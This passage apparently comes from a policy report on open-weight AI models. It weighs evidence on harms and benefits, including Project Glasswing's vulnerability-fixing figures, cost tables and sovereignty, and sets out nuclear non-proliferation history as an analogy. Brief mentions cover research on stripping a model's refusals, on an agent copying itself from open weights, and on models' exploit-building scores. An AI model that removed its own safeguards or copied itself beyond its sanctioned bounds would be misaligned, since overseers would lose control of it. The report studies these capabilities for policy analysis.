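The public record offers only limited support for that concern so far. The Korean case is the best example if CrowdStrike has the right suspect, and the attacker who used Telegram may be another. But security companies follow state groups closely and know their habits, so they may recognise a state's hackers more easily than newcomers. The record could therefore undercount newcomers, the group that UNIDIR worries about.

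The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, October 2026) examines how mistakes by AI developers, companies that distribute models, and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It sets out two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may happen.

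Falsifiable predictions are better than warnings that AI could cause a disaster at some unspecified time. But predictions about how the first attack will happen can be checked only after it happens, so years without an attack would leave the dispute between Saxe and Lambert unresolved. Resolving it sooner would require regular estimates of smaller harms, such as the share of investigated break-ins in which the attacker ran an open model privately.

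Saxe wants a new organisation to produce estimates of this kind. It would use statistical models to infer what nobody can observe directly, such as how ransomware gangs use AI, and would also track how defenders use it. He knew of no American or allied government body that did this. He said donors were ready to pay for it, and the difficulty was finding someone who knew enough about AI, security and statistics to run it.

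## Evidence of benefits to users, researchers and defenders

The benefits of open-weight models should be easier to measure than the harms, because attackers hide their use of AI and most other users have no reason to. Some benefits are easier to measure, but people would still get many of them if developers kept the weights private and sold cheap access, so those benefits are a poor argument for release.

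### Downloads and prices

In early September 2026, Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 showed 410,074 downloads in the previous month, although the weights had been public for well under a month. Few of those downloads can have come from separate people running the model, since it needs a server full of data-centre chips. An automated system may download the same files many times, and a hosting company can serve thousands of customers from one copy. The card also listed 37 compressed versions and only three fine-tuned ones, so the early interest was mostly in running the model more cheaply.

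Cost is the benefit with the best data. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives Artificial Analysis's scores and average costs for several models at high or maximum reasoning settings:

| Model | Weights | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 53 | $0.44 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 60 | $0.68 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 60 | $0.84 |
| Grok 4.6 | Closed | 61 | $0.84 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 63 | $2.34 |

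A company that runs a million such tasks a month would save $1.66 million by switching from Claude Opus 5 to GLM-5.3. It would save $1.5 million by switching to Grok 4.6, which is closed and scores slightly higher. So in this comparison, about 90% of the saving doesn't require open weights. Any hosting company can sell access to GLM-5.3, and competition from open models like it may be one reason some closed models are cheap. That effect could be large, but a list of prices isn't enough to measure it.

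Frank argues that such savings help start-ups survive in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, written for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. His evidence is two anecdotes. One start-up founder cut his personal AI bill from $800 a month to nothing, and the AI assistant Lindy switched from the closed Claude Sonnet to the open DeepSeek V4 Flash. The founder's figure presumably excludes the cost of the computer and its electricity, and Lindy might also have saved money with a cheaper closed model.

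### What requires the weights

| Benefit | Can cheap closed access provide it? |
|---|---|
| Low prices | Mostly |
| Adapting a model to one's own work | Partly, where the developer sells fine-tuning |
| Keeping data on one's own machines | No |
| Working offline or without network delay | No |
| Keeping the same version for years | Only if the developer agrees |
| Studying or changing the weights | Only by arrangement with the developer |

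Brookings gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, which can't wait even tens of milliseconds for a distant server and has to keep working when the connection fails. A drone can't carry the hardware to run a large model, so the benefit of running a model on the device comes from small ones. Companies with confidential data have more use for large models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names control over such data as a main reason businesses and researchers choose models they can host themselves.

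Much safety research needs the weights too. Anthropic could measure the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals only because Z.ai had published the model, and Air and colleagues needed Qwen's weights to test whether an agent could copy itself. Outsiders can repeat both experiments. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says open-weight models have enabled breakthrough research. A count of important findings that depended on them would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have made one.

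Researchers don't always need the strongest model. O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights, about a hundredth of GLM-5.3's size. But results from small models may not hold for large ones, so keeping the largest private would hinder some research. A developer could let vetted researchers work with its weights on a secure server, but it would then decide who could scrutinize its model.

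### Project Glasswing

Open-weight supporters also argue that wide access helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. The largest public test of AI for this used a closed model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), in April the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

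Anthropic reported in its first update on the project that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about a month, but it published no total for how many they fixed. Mozilla had the clearest success, finding and fixing 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Much better information exists about a separate effort in which Anthropic itself scanned open-source software. By early June, maintainers, the people who look after these programs, had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By 2 November they had fixed 629 of 5,087, across 680 projects, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard. The share of reported flaws that had been fixed rose from 6% to 12%, but the number still unfixed also rose,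 from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. About 30,000 more candidate flaws had never reached a maintainer.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them after early September. VulnCheck, a security company, took these figures from a ledger that Anthropic publishes beside its dashboard. But in September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard showed 421 fixes when the ledger showed 202. The dashboard's total has since risen by 208, so the claim that fixing has almost stopped depends on which of Anthropic's records is right. VulnCheck had itself traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, which suggests that the ledger is incomplete.

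Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's data and found that some of the criticism was justified and some was based on a misreading. He also noted that neither set of figures covers flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own software and quietly repair. The public record therefore understates what Glasswing achieved, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

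The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws already reported and flaws the maintainer is unlikely to fix. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, had examined 34 reports by early November. He rejected 19 and confirmed six, all of low severity. These reports came through a newer service that leaves the checking to maintainers, so they show how much work unchecked reports create, but not how accurate the checked ones are. VulnCheck nevertheless treats them as evidence against the 94.2% figure.

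Anthropic introduced that service because its own reviewers couldn't keep up. In October it had over 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed about 6,000, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

### Did defenders lack access or time?

Mythos Preview was available to about 50 organisations at first and later to 150 more. Most of the 680 projects that received reports probably couldn't use the model. In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access to security professionals who apply and qualify, but until then a competent volunteer or a small hospital's security team had little chance of getting Anthropic's best model without the usual blocks. They could have used an open-weight model without applying, as Hugging Face's investigators did after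 Claude refused to help with their work.

But more access to a model that finds flaws wouldn't have cleared the backlog, because there were too few people to check and repair them. Górny (2026), a volunteer who packages software for Gentoo Linux, writes in *The next circle of security hell* that "everyone and their chatbot became security researchers". Even after discarding the junk, he says, maintainers have to judge whether each flaw matters and whether the proposed repair breaks something else.

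Two other programmes did better, apparently because they put more effort into fixing flaws. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code rather than waiting for volunteers. The security firm Trail of Bits submits fixes with its reports to 70 open-source projects. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 (23%) of the 2,036 potential flaws it had reported, and another 213 fixes were awaiting a decision. These projects may be better staffed than the ones Anthropic scanned, so the comparison is rough.

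When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it published a ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The weights weren't public yet, so the ledger isn't direct evidence for the benefits of open weights. Security teams working with Z.ai had found the flaws, and one company, Clouditera Security, had submitted 56% of them, as the Italian site Noze reported. The arrangement was much like Glasswing, with selected defenders using a model that nobody else could download.

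It is also unclear how many of the flaws were fixed. Four days after the announcement, the ledger listed 53 as disclosed and 2,383 as still under embargo, with no count of repairs. It listed 1,097 as high or critical, but SemiAnalysis quotes Z.ai's blog as calling the same number "medium-to-high", so fewer of them may be serious. The best argument that open weights help defenders still rests on low cost, private use and the absence of refusals, because nobody has counted the resulting repairs.

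### From a fix to a protected computer

Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in a library that reads image files. The maintainer confirms it and fixes the current version. Older versions remain in use, so somebody has to adapt the fix to each one. Hundreds of other programs may contain a copy of the library, and each developer has to issue an update. A hospital then has to test that update with its scanners before installing it.

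Any of these steps can fail. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), the security researcher Nisimi discusses "backport gaps", fixes that exist in a project's main code but are missing from a version people use. Finding these gaps used to be very hard and is now very easy. Attackers can look for them too, since the fix shows where the flaw is. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises a similar warning by Anil Madhavapeddy that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which leaves maintainers less time to issue an update.

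Anthropic's count of 629 fixes covers only the first of these steps, and its dashboard cautions that users may not have installed them. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found that flaws which attackers exploit typically take three months to patch, according to a headline in the magazine that published Poireault. If half of systems are still unpatched after three months, and the number keeps halving at that rate, a capability lag of four months leaves

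(1/2)^(4/3) ≈ 40%

of them exposed when an equally capable open model arrives. For flaws with no fix at all, the exposed share is 100%. So the months of advance access that Glasswing gave defenders were useful, but Anthropic's backlog suggests they weren't long enough for most of the open-source flaws it found.

### Sovereignty and concentration

Governments have another reason to want open weights, which is that a country relying on a closed American model can lose it through a decision made in Washington. A US order in June 2026 showed this risk when it led Anthropic to withdraw its two best models. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that the risk may push countries towards Chinese AI. It also warns that restrictions give control to a few companies and American agencies, and draw money and attention away from patching, but it accepts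 that holding back Mythos temporarily may have been right.

There is good evidence that governments build on open weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports on an index, co-written by its author, of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty involve large language models, and 40 of those disclose how they were built. Nineteen of the 40 started from an open-weight model, 17 trained one from scratch and four did both, so open weights contributed to 23, or 58%. The 17 projects trained from scratch suggest that some governments have another option. The index doesn't measure how good the resulting models are or how many people use them.

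Open models give governments only partial independence. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, says Chinese open models "simply" replace one dependency with another. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's approach with Huawei's in telecommunications, where the profit and influence come from everything sold around the free product. This dependency is weaker than one based on a subscription, because a government keeps the model it has already downloaded, though it can lose access to the next one.

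According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), Beijing announced draft export controls in October that signalled a possible shift away from its long support for open weights. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* examines the implications for sovereignty. Months earlier, China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and the options included a ban on public release. Countries that plan to keep building on Chinese releases are taking the risk that Beijing will impose such a ban.

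Chips are a second source of dependence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a survey that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the kind of chips AI needs. The United States and China together had 49 of the 101 cloud regions with such chips. A country without these chips can run small open models on ordinary servers but has to rent foreign hardware to run the largest.

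Brookings worries that a few companies with closed models could gain enough influence over US regulators to keep competitors out. It also expects open models to support a greater variety of harnesses, since anyone can build one and adapt the model to it. Both predictions are reasonable, but neither Brookings nor Frank measures how a restriction would affect prices or the number of new companies. The companies that would gain from open weights are also large, as the signatures on July's industry letter showed.

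### Does restriction push use out of sight?

Gomes makes a more ambitious argument. He claims that if governments restrict access to models without offering a supervised alternative, users will move to smuggled chips, unapproved software and foreign providers, where nobody can check what they do. The restriction would then reduce visibility more than it reduces risk. His evidence consists mainly of three indicators:

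| Indicator | Why it is weak evidence |
|---|---|
| A smuggling network moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025 | It concerns limits on chips, and American prosecutors caught it |
| In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees used prohibited public AI tools | Employees were evading their employer's rules, often perhaps with closed tools whose developers keep logs |
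| Hugging Face hosted over two million public models by 2025 | The number grew while publishing models was legal, so no restriction caused it |

The first two show that people evade restrictions, but not that evasion cancels out the restrictions' benefit. If a rule stops 90 careless users and drives ten determined ones into hiding, it reduces both visibility and risk. Whether the lower risk justifies the lost visibility depends on whether the ten are the dangerous ones, and they may well be.

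Gomes's argument also fits closed models better than open ones. A ban on Claude could push its users off a service that keeps logs and onto private models. But restricting new open-weight releases could move some users the other way, to closed services, where their activity would be more visible.

A proper test would compare similar users before and after a restriction. The American order of June might have allowed such a comparison, but GLM-5.2 came out within days of it, so either event could explain a rise in the use of Chinese models. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether limiting one provider controls a capability or only who can get it easily. Making access harder may not matter much to a state agency, but it may be enough to deter an impatient criminal.

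### The cost of limiting only the strongest models

Supporters of limits can accept most of these benefits but argue that they come from models below the dangerous level. Drones use small models, Lindy chose one of DeepSeek's cheaper models, and much safety research uses modestly sized models. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a tiered approach, in which developers decide how openly to release a model based on its assessed risk.

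The price table gives a rough idea of what users would lose without stronger open models. If every developer had stopped publishing stronger models after GLM-5.2, users of open weights would have lost seven points on the index but would still have had a model at $0.44 per task. That loss is moderate in August 2026, but it would grow because closed models would keep improving while the best open one did not. After two or three years, many users would have to choose between an outdated model and a closed one.

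Opponents answer that nobody can separate a model's hacking skill from its coding skill. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's hacking ability results from its strong coding and reasoning. In its model card, Z.ai describes GLM-5.3's hacking ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected during further training, although Axios reported that this training included practice at finding flaws. If models that code well inevitably hack well, limiting dangerous models will also limit good coding models, which are among the most valuable to businesses and defenders.

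Z.ai's own test results support this only in part:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 46.2 | 67.5 | 66.9 |
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym (attacks completed in two hours, of 869) | 29 | 36 | 105 |

Kimi K3 programs about as well as GLM-5.3 and is nearly as good at finding flaws, but it completed only a third as many attacks. The British and American institutes measured almost the same ExploitBench score for Kimi K3, so Z.ai's testing alone doesn't explain the gap. A developer can apparently publish a model that programs well but is much weaker at exploiting flaws, and defenders mostly need to find and repair them.

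Such a gap may not last after release. Further training alone turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, and another well-funded team could try the same with Kimi K3's weights.

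## The historical record of nuclear non-proliferation

Supporters of limits on AI often cite the control of nuclear weapons as a precedent. Most nuclear controls concern uranium and plutonium, because governments that have wanted a bomb since 1945 have struggled mostly to produce the material that explodes. These controls did not depend on keeping the idea of the bomb secret, since the American government published a general account of how it had made the weapons days after bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

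### Why the material is hard to make

In a nuclear explosion, neutrons split the nuclei of heavy atoms. This releases energy and more neutrons, which split more nuclei. Weapons use uranium-235 or plutonium-239 for this chain reaction.

Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical but about 1% heavier. An enrichment plant has to separate the two by that small difference in weight, and modern plants use thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges to do it. Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, including seven of uranium-235, and loses none of those seven:

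| Share of uranium-235 | Typical use | Atoms of uranium-238 left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 993 |
| 4% | Fuel for power stations | 168 |
| 20% | Fuel for some research reactors | 28 |
| 90% | Weapons | About 1 |

By the time the plant has made ordinary fuel, it has removed 825 of the 993 unwanted atoms, or 83%. A country that can make its own fuel has therefore done most of the work of making bomb material.

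Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. A reactor produces it from uranium-238, and a separate plant extracts it from used fuel so radioactive that staff handle it by remote control. Producing plutonium and enriching uranium both require large industrial sites that are difficult to hide.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment to test how much protection secrecy gave. It asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left the next year (National Security Archive, 2025). The name reflected a worry that an unknown number of countries would get the bomb after France became the fourth to have it.

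The physicists could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that nobody would give away an answer through a facial expression. They finished after about three years. Livermore's experts judged that the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to the one at Hiroshima.

The three physicists ranked in the top quarter of new American PhDs and could use Livermore's library and computers. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists had not known. James Frank, who edited the laboratory's report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it.

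The experiment also stopped at a paper design, which had taken about three person-years. The report estimated that the plants to produce the plutonium would cost about $60 million to build, roughly $600 million in today's money, and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. Censors still withhold most of the report, including the list of public sources the physicists used. The National Security Archive accepts that design information deserves special protection but considers access to fissile material the most significant barrier.

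### What the blueprints left out

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that a country needs tacit knowledge, or practical know-how, as well as a good design to build nuclear weapons. They say that if every experienced designer died without training a successor, a later generation would have to partly reinvent the bomb, even if the textbooks survived.

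Their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, gives some of the evidence. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain also took longer than the United States, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

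The Soviet case is hard to interpret because the country also had to build a plutonium industry after a devastating war. Livermore's early history better separates the problem of designing a bomb from that of building the industry to make it. Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that when the laboratory opened in 1952, its designers had all the documents from Los Alamos, but their first two tests still failed. One didn't knock down the tower that held the device. However, the designers had chosen unfamiliar designs, so a team copying a proven one might have done better.

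Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower and more expensive but probably doesn't stop it. MacKenzie and Spinardi likewise accept that a country willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly, as South Africa to some extent did. Know-how can also become easier to buy. Dennis gives the example of a standard method for copying DNA, which once needed a technician with "golden hands" and now needs a machine and some training. But buying equipment doesn't always save much time. Iraq bought equipment for its nuclear programme very successfully, but its staff still needed time to learn to operate it.

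### International ownership, 1946

The first American proposal for controlling the bomb would have barred countries from running nuclear plants that could be used to make bombs. A board led by David Lilienthal, with Robert Oppenheimer as its main scientist, wrote *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* for a government committee under Dean Acheson. The report argued that inspection alone could not work. If rival countries ran their own plants, each would suspect the others of making bombs, and inspectors would have to prove the suspicion wrong in every case.

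The report therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease all the world's useful uranium and thorium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries could still do most research and run safer power reactors under licence. This would have simplified the inspectors' job, because any enrichment plant outside the authority would have been illegal, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also have done advanced research. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the board feared that an agency that only enforced rules would know too little to recognise a new threat.

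The plan depended on Soviet cooperation, and there was little sign of it. When the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow in December 1945, the Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, then made it stricter. He wanted violators punished swiftly, with no great-power veto in the Security Council. On 14 June 1946 he told the United Nations that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) recounts. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and rejected the plan. Baruch's changes made agreement harder, but the original might well have failed too, since Stalin was already building a bomb,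 which the Soviet Union tested in 1949.

### The treaty bargain

No later agreement went nearly as far. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT, opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It left nuclear plants in national hands and combined three promises:

- Countries without nuclear weapons agreed never to acquire them and to accept inspections.
- All members kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and those who had it agreed to share it.
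- The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep theirs for the time being, but had to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

About 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel never have. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

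The right to peaceful technology helped persuade countries to join the treaty, but it also created the problem Lilienthal's board had wanted to avoid. A member may build an enrichment plant, operate it legally for years, and then leave the treaty after completing most of the work needed to make a bomb.

### How inspectors count uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections. Members declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough for one bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics have long argued that a skilled state could build a bomb with less.

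For each plant and period, inspectors calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The recorded and measured amounts of material rarely match exactly, because every measurement has some error. Suppose a plant extracts 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its instruments are accurate to 1%. The uncertainty is then 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors could not detect the theft of enough for one bomb from the accounts alone. At a small laboratory that handles 80 kilograms a year, the same instruments would leave an uncertainty of 0.8 kilograms, a tenth of a significant quantity. At the largest plants, inspectors depend much more on cameras, seals and frequent visits.

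A bigger weakness came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had secretly worked on enrichment at undeclared sites while it was a treaty member under inspection. It used calutrons, machines from the American wartime project that other countries had long abandoned. Dennis thinks intelligence agencies missed this partly because they assumed Iraq would start with newer technology. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but signing it is voluntary.

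### Suppliers, allies and air strikes

India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on lists of equipment that members would sell only under conditions such as inspections. After the discoveries in Iraq, the group added to its lists goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

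Such lists cost exporters money, so there is always pressure to shorten them. President Kennedy had described this problem in 1963, when a reporter at a press conference asked about Western Europe's growing trade with the Soviet Union. He was referring to an older Western list, which covered strategic exports to communist countries. He said that some allies depended on trade and that there was constant pressure to dilute the list, although NATO members had generally observed it.

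Export controls make a bomb harder to get, while security guarantees reduce the need for one. West Germany and Japan could rely on American weapons for their defence. The United States could also threaten to withdraw its protection, and in the 1970s it used this leverage to end South Korea's secret weapons programme. It put similar pressure on Taiwan.

Sanctions have a mixed record. They helped bring Iran to a 2015 agreement that strictly limited its enrichment, but the United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%. North Korea has built up its arsenal despite twenty years of UN sanctions.

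Military force has had equally mixed results. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, after which Iraq put far more people and money into its secret enrichment work. An Israeli strike on a Syrian reactor in 2007 seems to have ended Syria's nuclear programme.

### Kennedy's fear and the outcome

Kennedy made the best-known forecast of nuclear proliferation at the same press conference, saying he was "haunted by the feeling" that the number of nuclear powers would soon multiply (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). The table compares his figures with the countries now thought to have had weapons or tested a device by each date.

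| Year | Kennedy's fear | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 4 at the time | 4 |
| 1970 | 10 | 6, including Israel |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7, including India |
| 2026 | No forecast | 9 |

Kennedy also mentioned 25 as a possibility for the 1970s. He was trying to win support for a ban on nuclear tests, and he said this might happen "unless we are successful". That August, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, at sea and in space, although they continued testing underground. Because governments acted on his warning, the low numbers prove neither that it was foolish nor that their action kept the numbers low.

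South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them around 1990 and then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet weapons and sent them to Russia. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, including Pakistan and North Korea, which built theirs later, and nine have them today.

### Why so few countries have the bomb

People usually give four explanations, and each has clear exceptions.

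| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and difficulty | No terrorist group has ever made fissile material | Pakistan and North Korea succeeded while poor |
| Alliances | West Germany, Japan and South Korea have no bomb | Britain and France built theirs as American allies |
| Lack of desire | Canada took part in the wartime project but never built a bomb | Iraq and Libya tried and failed |
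| The treaty | Only one member has left and built weapons | Iraq and Libya ran secret programmes as members |

Roughly thirty countries have seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons, though counts vary with the definition. The other 160 or so mostly lacked the interest, the means or both. Forecasters in the 1960s tended to list the countries that could build nuclear weapons, which overstated how many would choose to. So lack of desire probably explains more of the gap between these forecasts and the outcome than any control does.

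The main test of nuclear controls is the twenty or so countries that showed interest in nuclear weapons and then stopped. Alliances seem to have mattered most for the countries with the best technology, because the United States could both protect and threaten them. But Sweden had no such alliance and gave up a serious programme in the 1960s, largely because its politicians came to doubt that the bomb would make the country safer.

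The effect of the treaty is harder to isolate. Before it opened for signature, six countries got the bomb in 23 years, about one every four years. Since then, four have done so in 58 years, or about one every 15. North Korea is the only one of those four that had joined the treaty before it got the bomb. The treaty may have contributed to this record, but countries with no interest in nuclear weapons had little reason not to join, and the countries that wanted them most may have got them before the treaty existed.

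The treaty probably helped more by changing what countries knew about their neighbours. A country is less likely to want a bomb if it can check that its rival isn't building one. Argentina and Brazil, for example, which both had secret nuclear programmes, began inspecting each other's plants in the early 1990s. The treaty also gave other governments legal grounds for sanctions.

Cost does little to explain the restraint of rich countries, but it is a major obstacle for everyone else. It is probably the main reason that only states have nuclear weapons. A weapons programme also takes years and needs large plants, which makes it hard to conceal and gives other governments time to respond. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that American intelligence followed even South Africa's small, covert programme in reasonable detail. Robert Selden, one of the Livermore physicists, later said that a terrorist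 group could make a weapon if it had a lot of technical skill and resources.

### Khan's network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor to Urenco, the European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers home to Pakistan. His team then bought parts from European companies, often as separate components that the export lists didn't cover.

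According to news reports that Dennis cites with some caution, China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. Dennis thinks this hardly sped up Pakistan's programme, because its engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb.

From the 1980s Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. It spread the work across workshops and trading companies in several countries, so no government with strict export rules saw the whole order. In October 2003 American and allied officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Pakistan's government pardoned him but kept him under house arrest for several years.

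Khan's network had offered Libya a complete system for making nuclear weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it, and points out that the country would have depended on its supplier for every missing skill. He may be right about Libya, but Iran, which had the same kind of equipment, also had enough engineers to build an enrichment industry based on Khan's designs.

### North Korea's withdrawal

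North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. When inspectors took samples in 1992, they found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The inspections had worked as intended, but the IAEA could not make North Korea explain the difference. In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the decision one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect.

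Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The agreement collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, arguing that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. It tested its first weapon in 2006. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that North Korea now has about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more.

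### The state of the controls in late 2026

The number of nuclear states has not grown since 2006, but the agreements that support non-proliferation are weakening. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counted 12,187 warheads worldwide in January 2026 and expects the total, which has fallen since the Cold War, to start rising again. That makes it harder for the nuclear powers to argue that they are keeping their promise to disarm.

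In May 2026, NPT members failed to agree on a final document at their review conference, for the third time in a row. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, reports that the dispute was over Iran, and that a single regional issue had also blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022. Chernenko (2026), in *Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия*, interviewed the head of the Russian delegation, who pointed to American and Israeli actions. The treaty remains in force, and the failed conference didn't change any member's legal obligations.

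Recent wars have also made nuclear weapons look more attractive to some governments. Ukraine gave up its Soviet weapons in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia later invaded. SIPRI reports that influential people, including some world leaders, now recommend nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack. But it adds that the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 calls that reasoning into question, since both countries had nuclear weapons.

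Iran is the most urgent case. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and nuclear facilities were hit again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites since then. In the latest quarter, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station.

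On 12 June 2025, Iran had told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), an Iranian state media report, cites Iran's ambassador as saying that blaming his country for the loss of monitoring means blaming the victim.

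Before the first strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains

440 × 0.6 / 25 ≈ 10.6

significant quantities of uranium-235. In November 2026 the agency still could not account for it.

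## Where the nuclear comparison fits and where it fails

Some people who compare AI with nuclear weapons are thinking of published weights in the hands of criminals, and others are thinking of chips in the hands of a rival government. An objection that refutes one of these comparisons may not refute the other.

### Who makes the comparison

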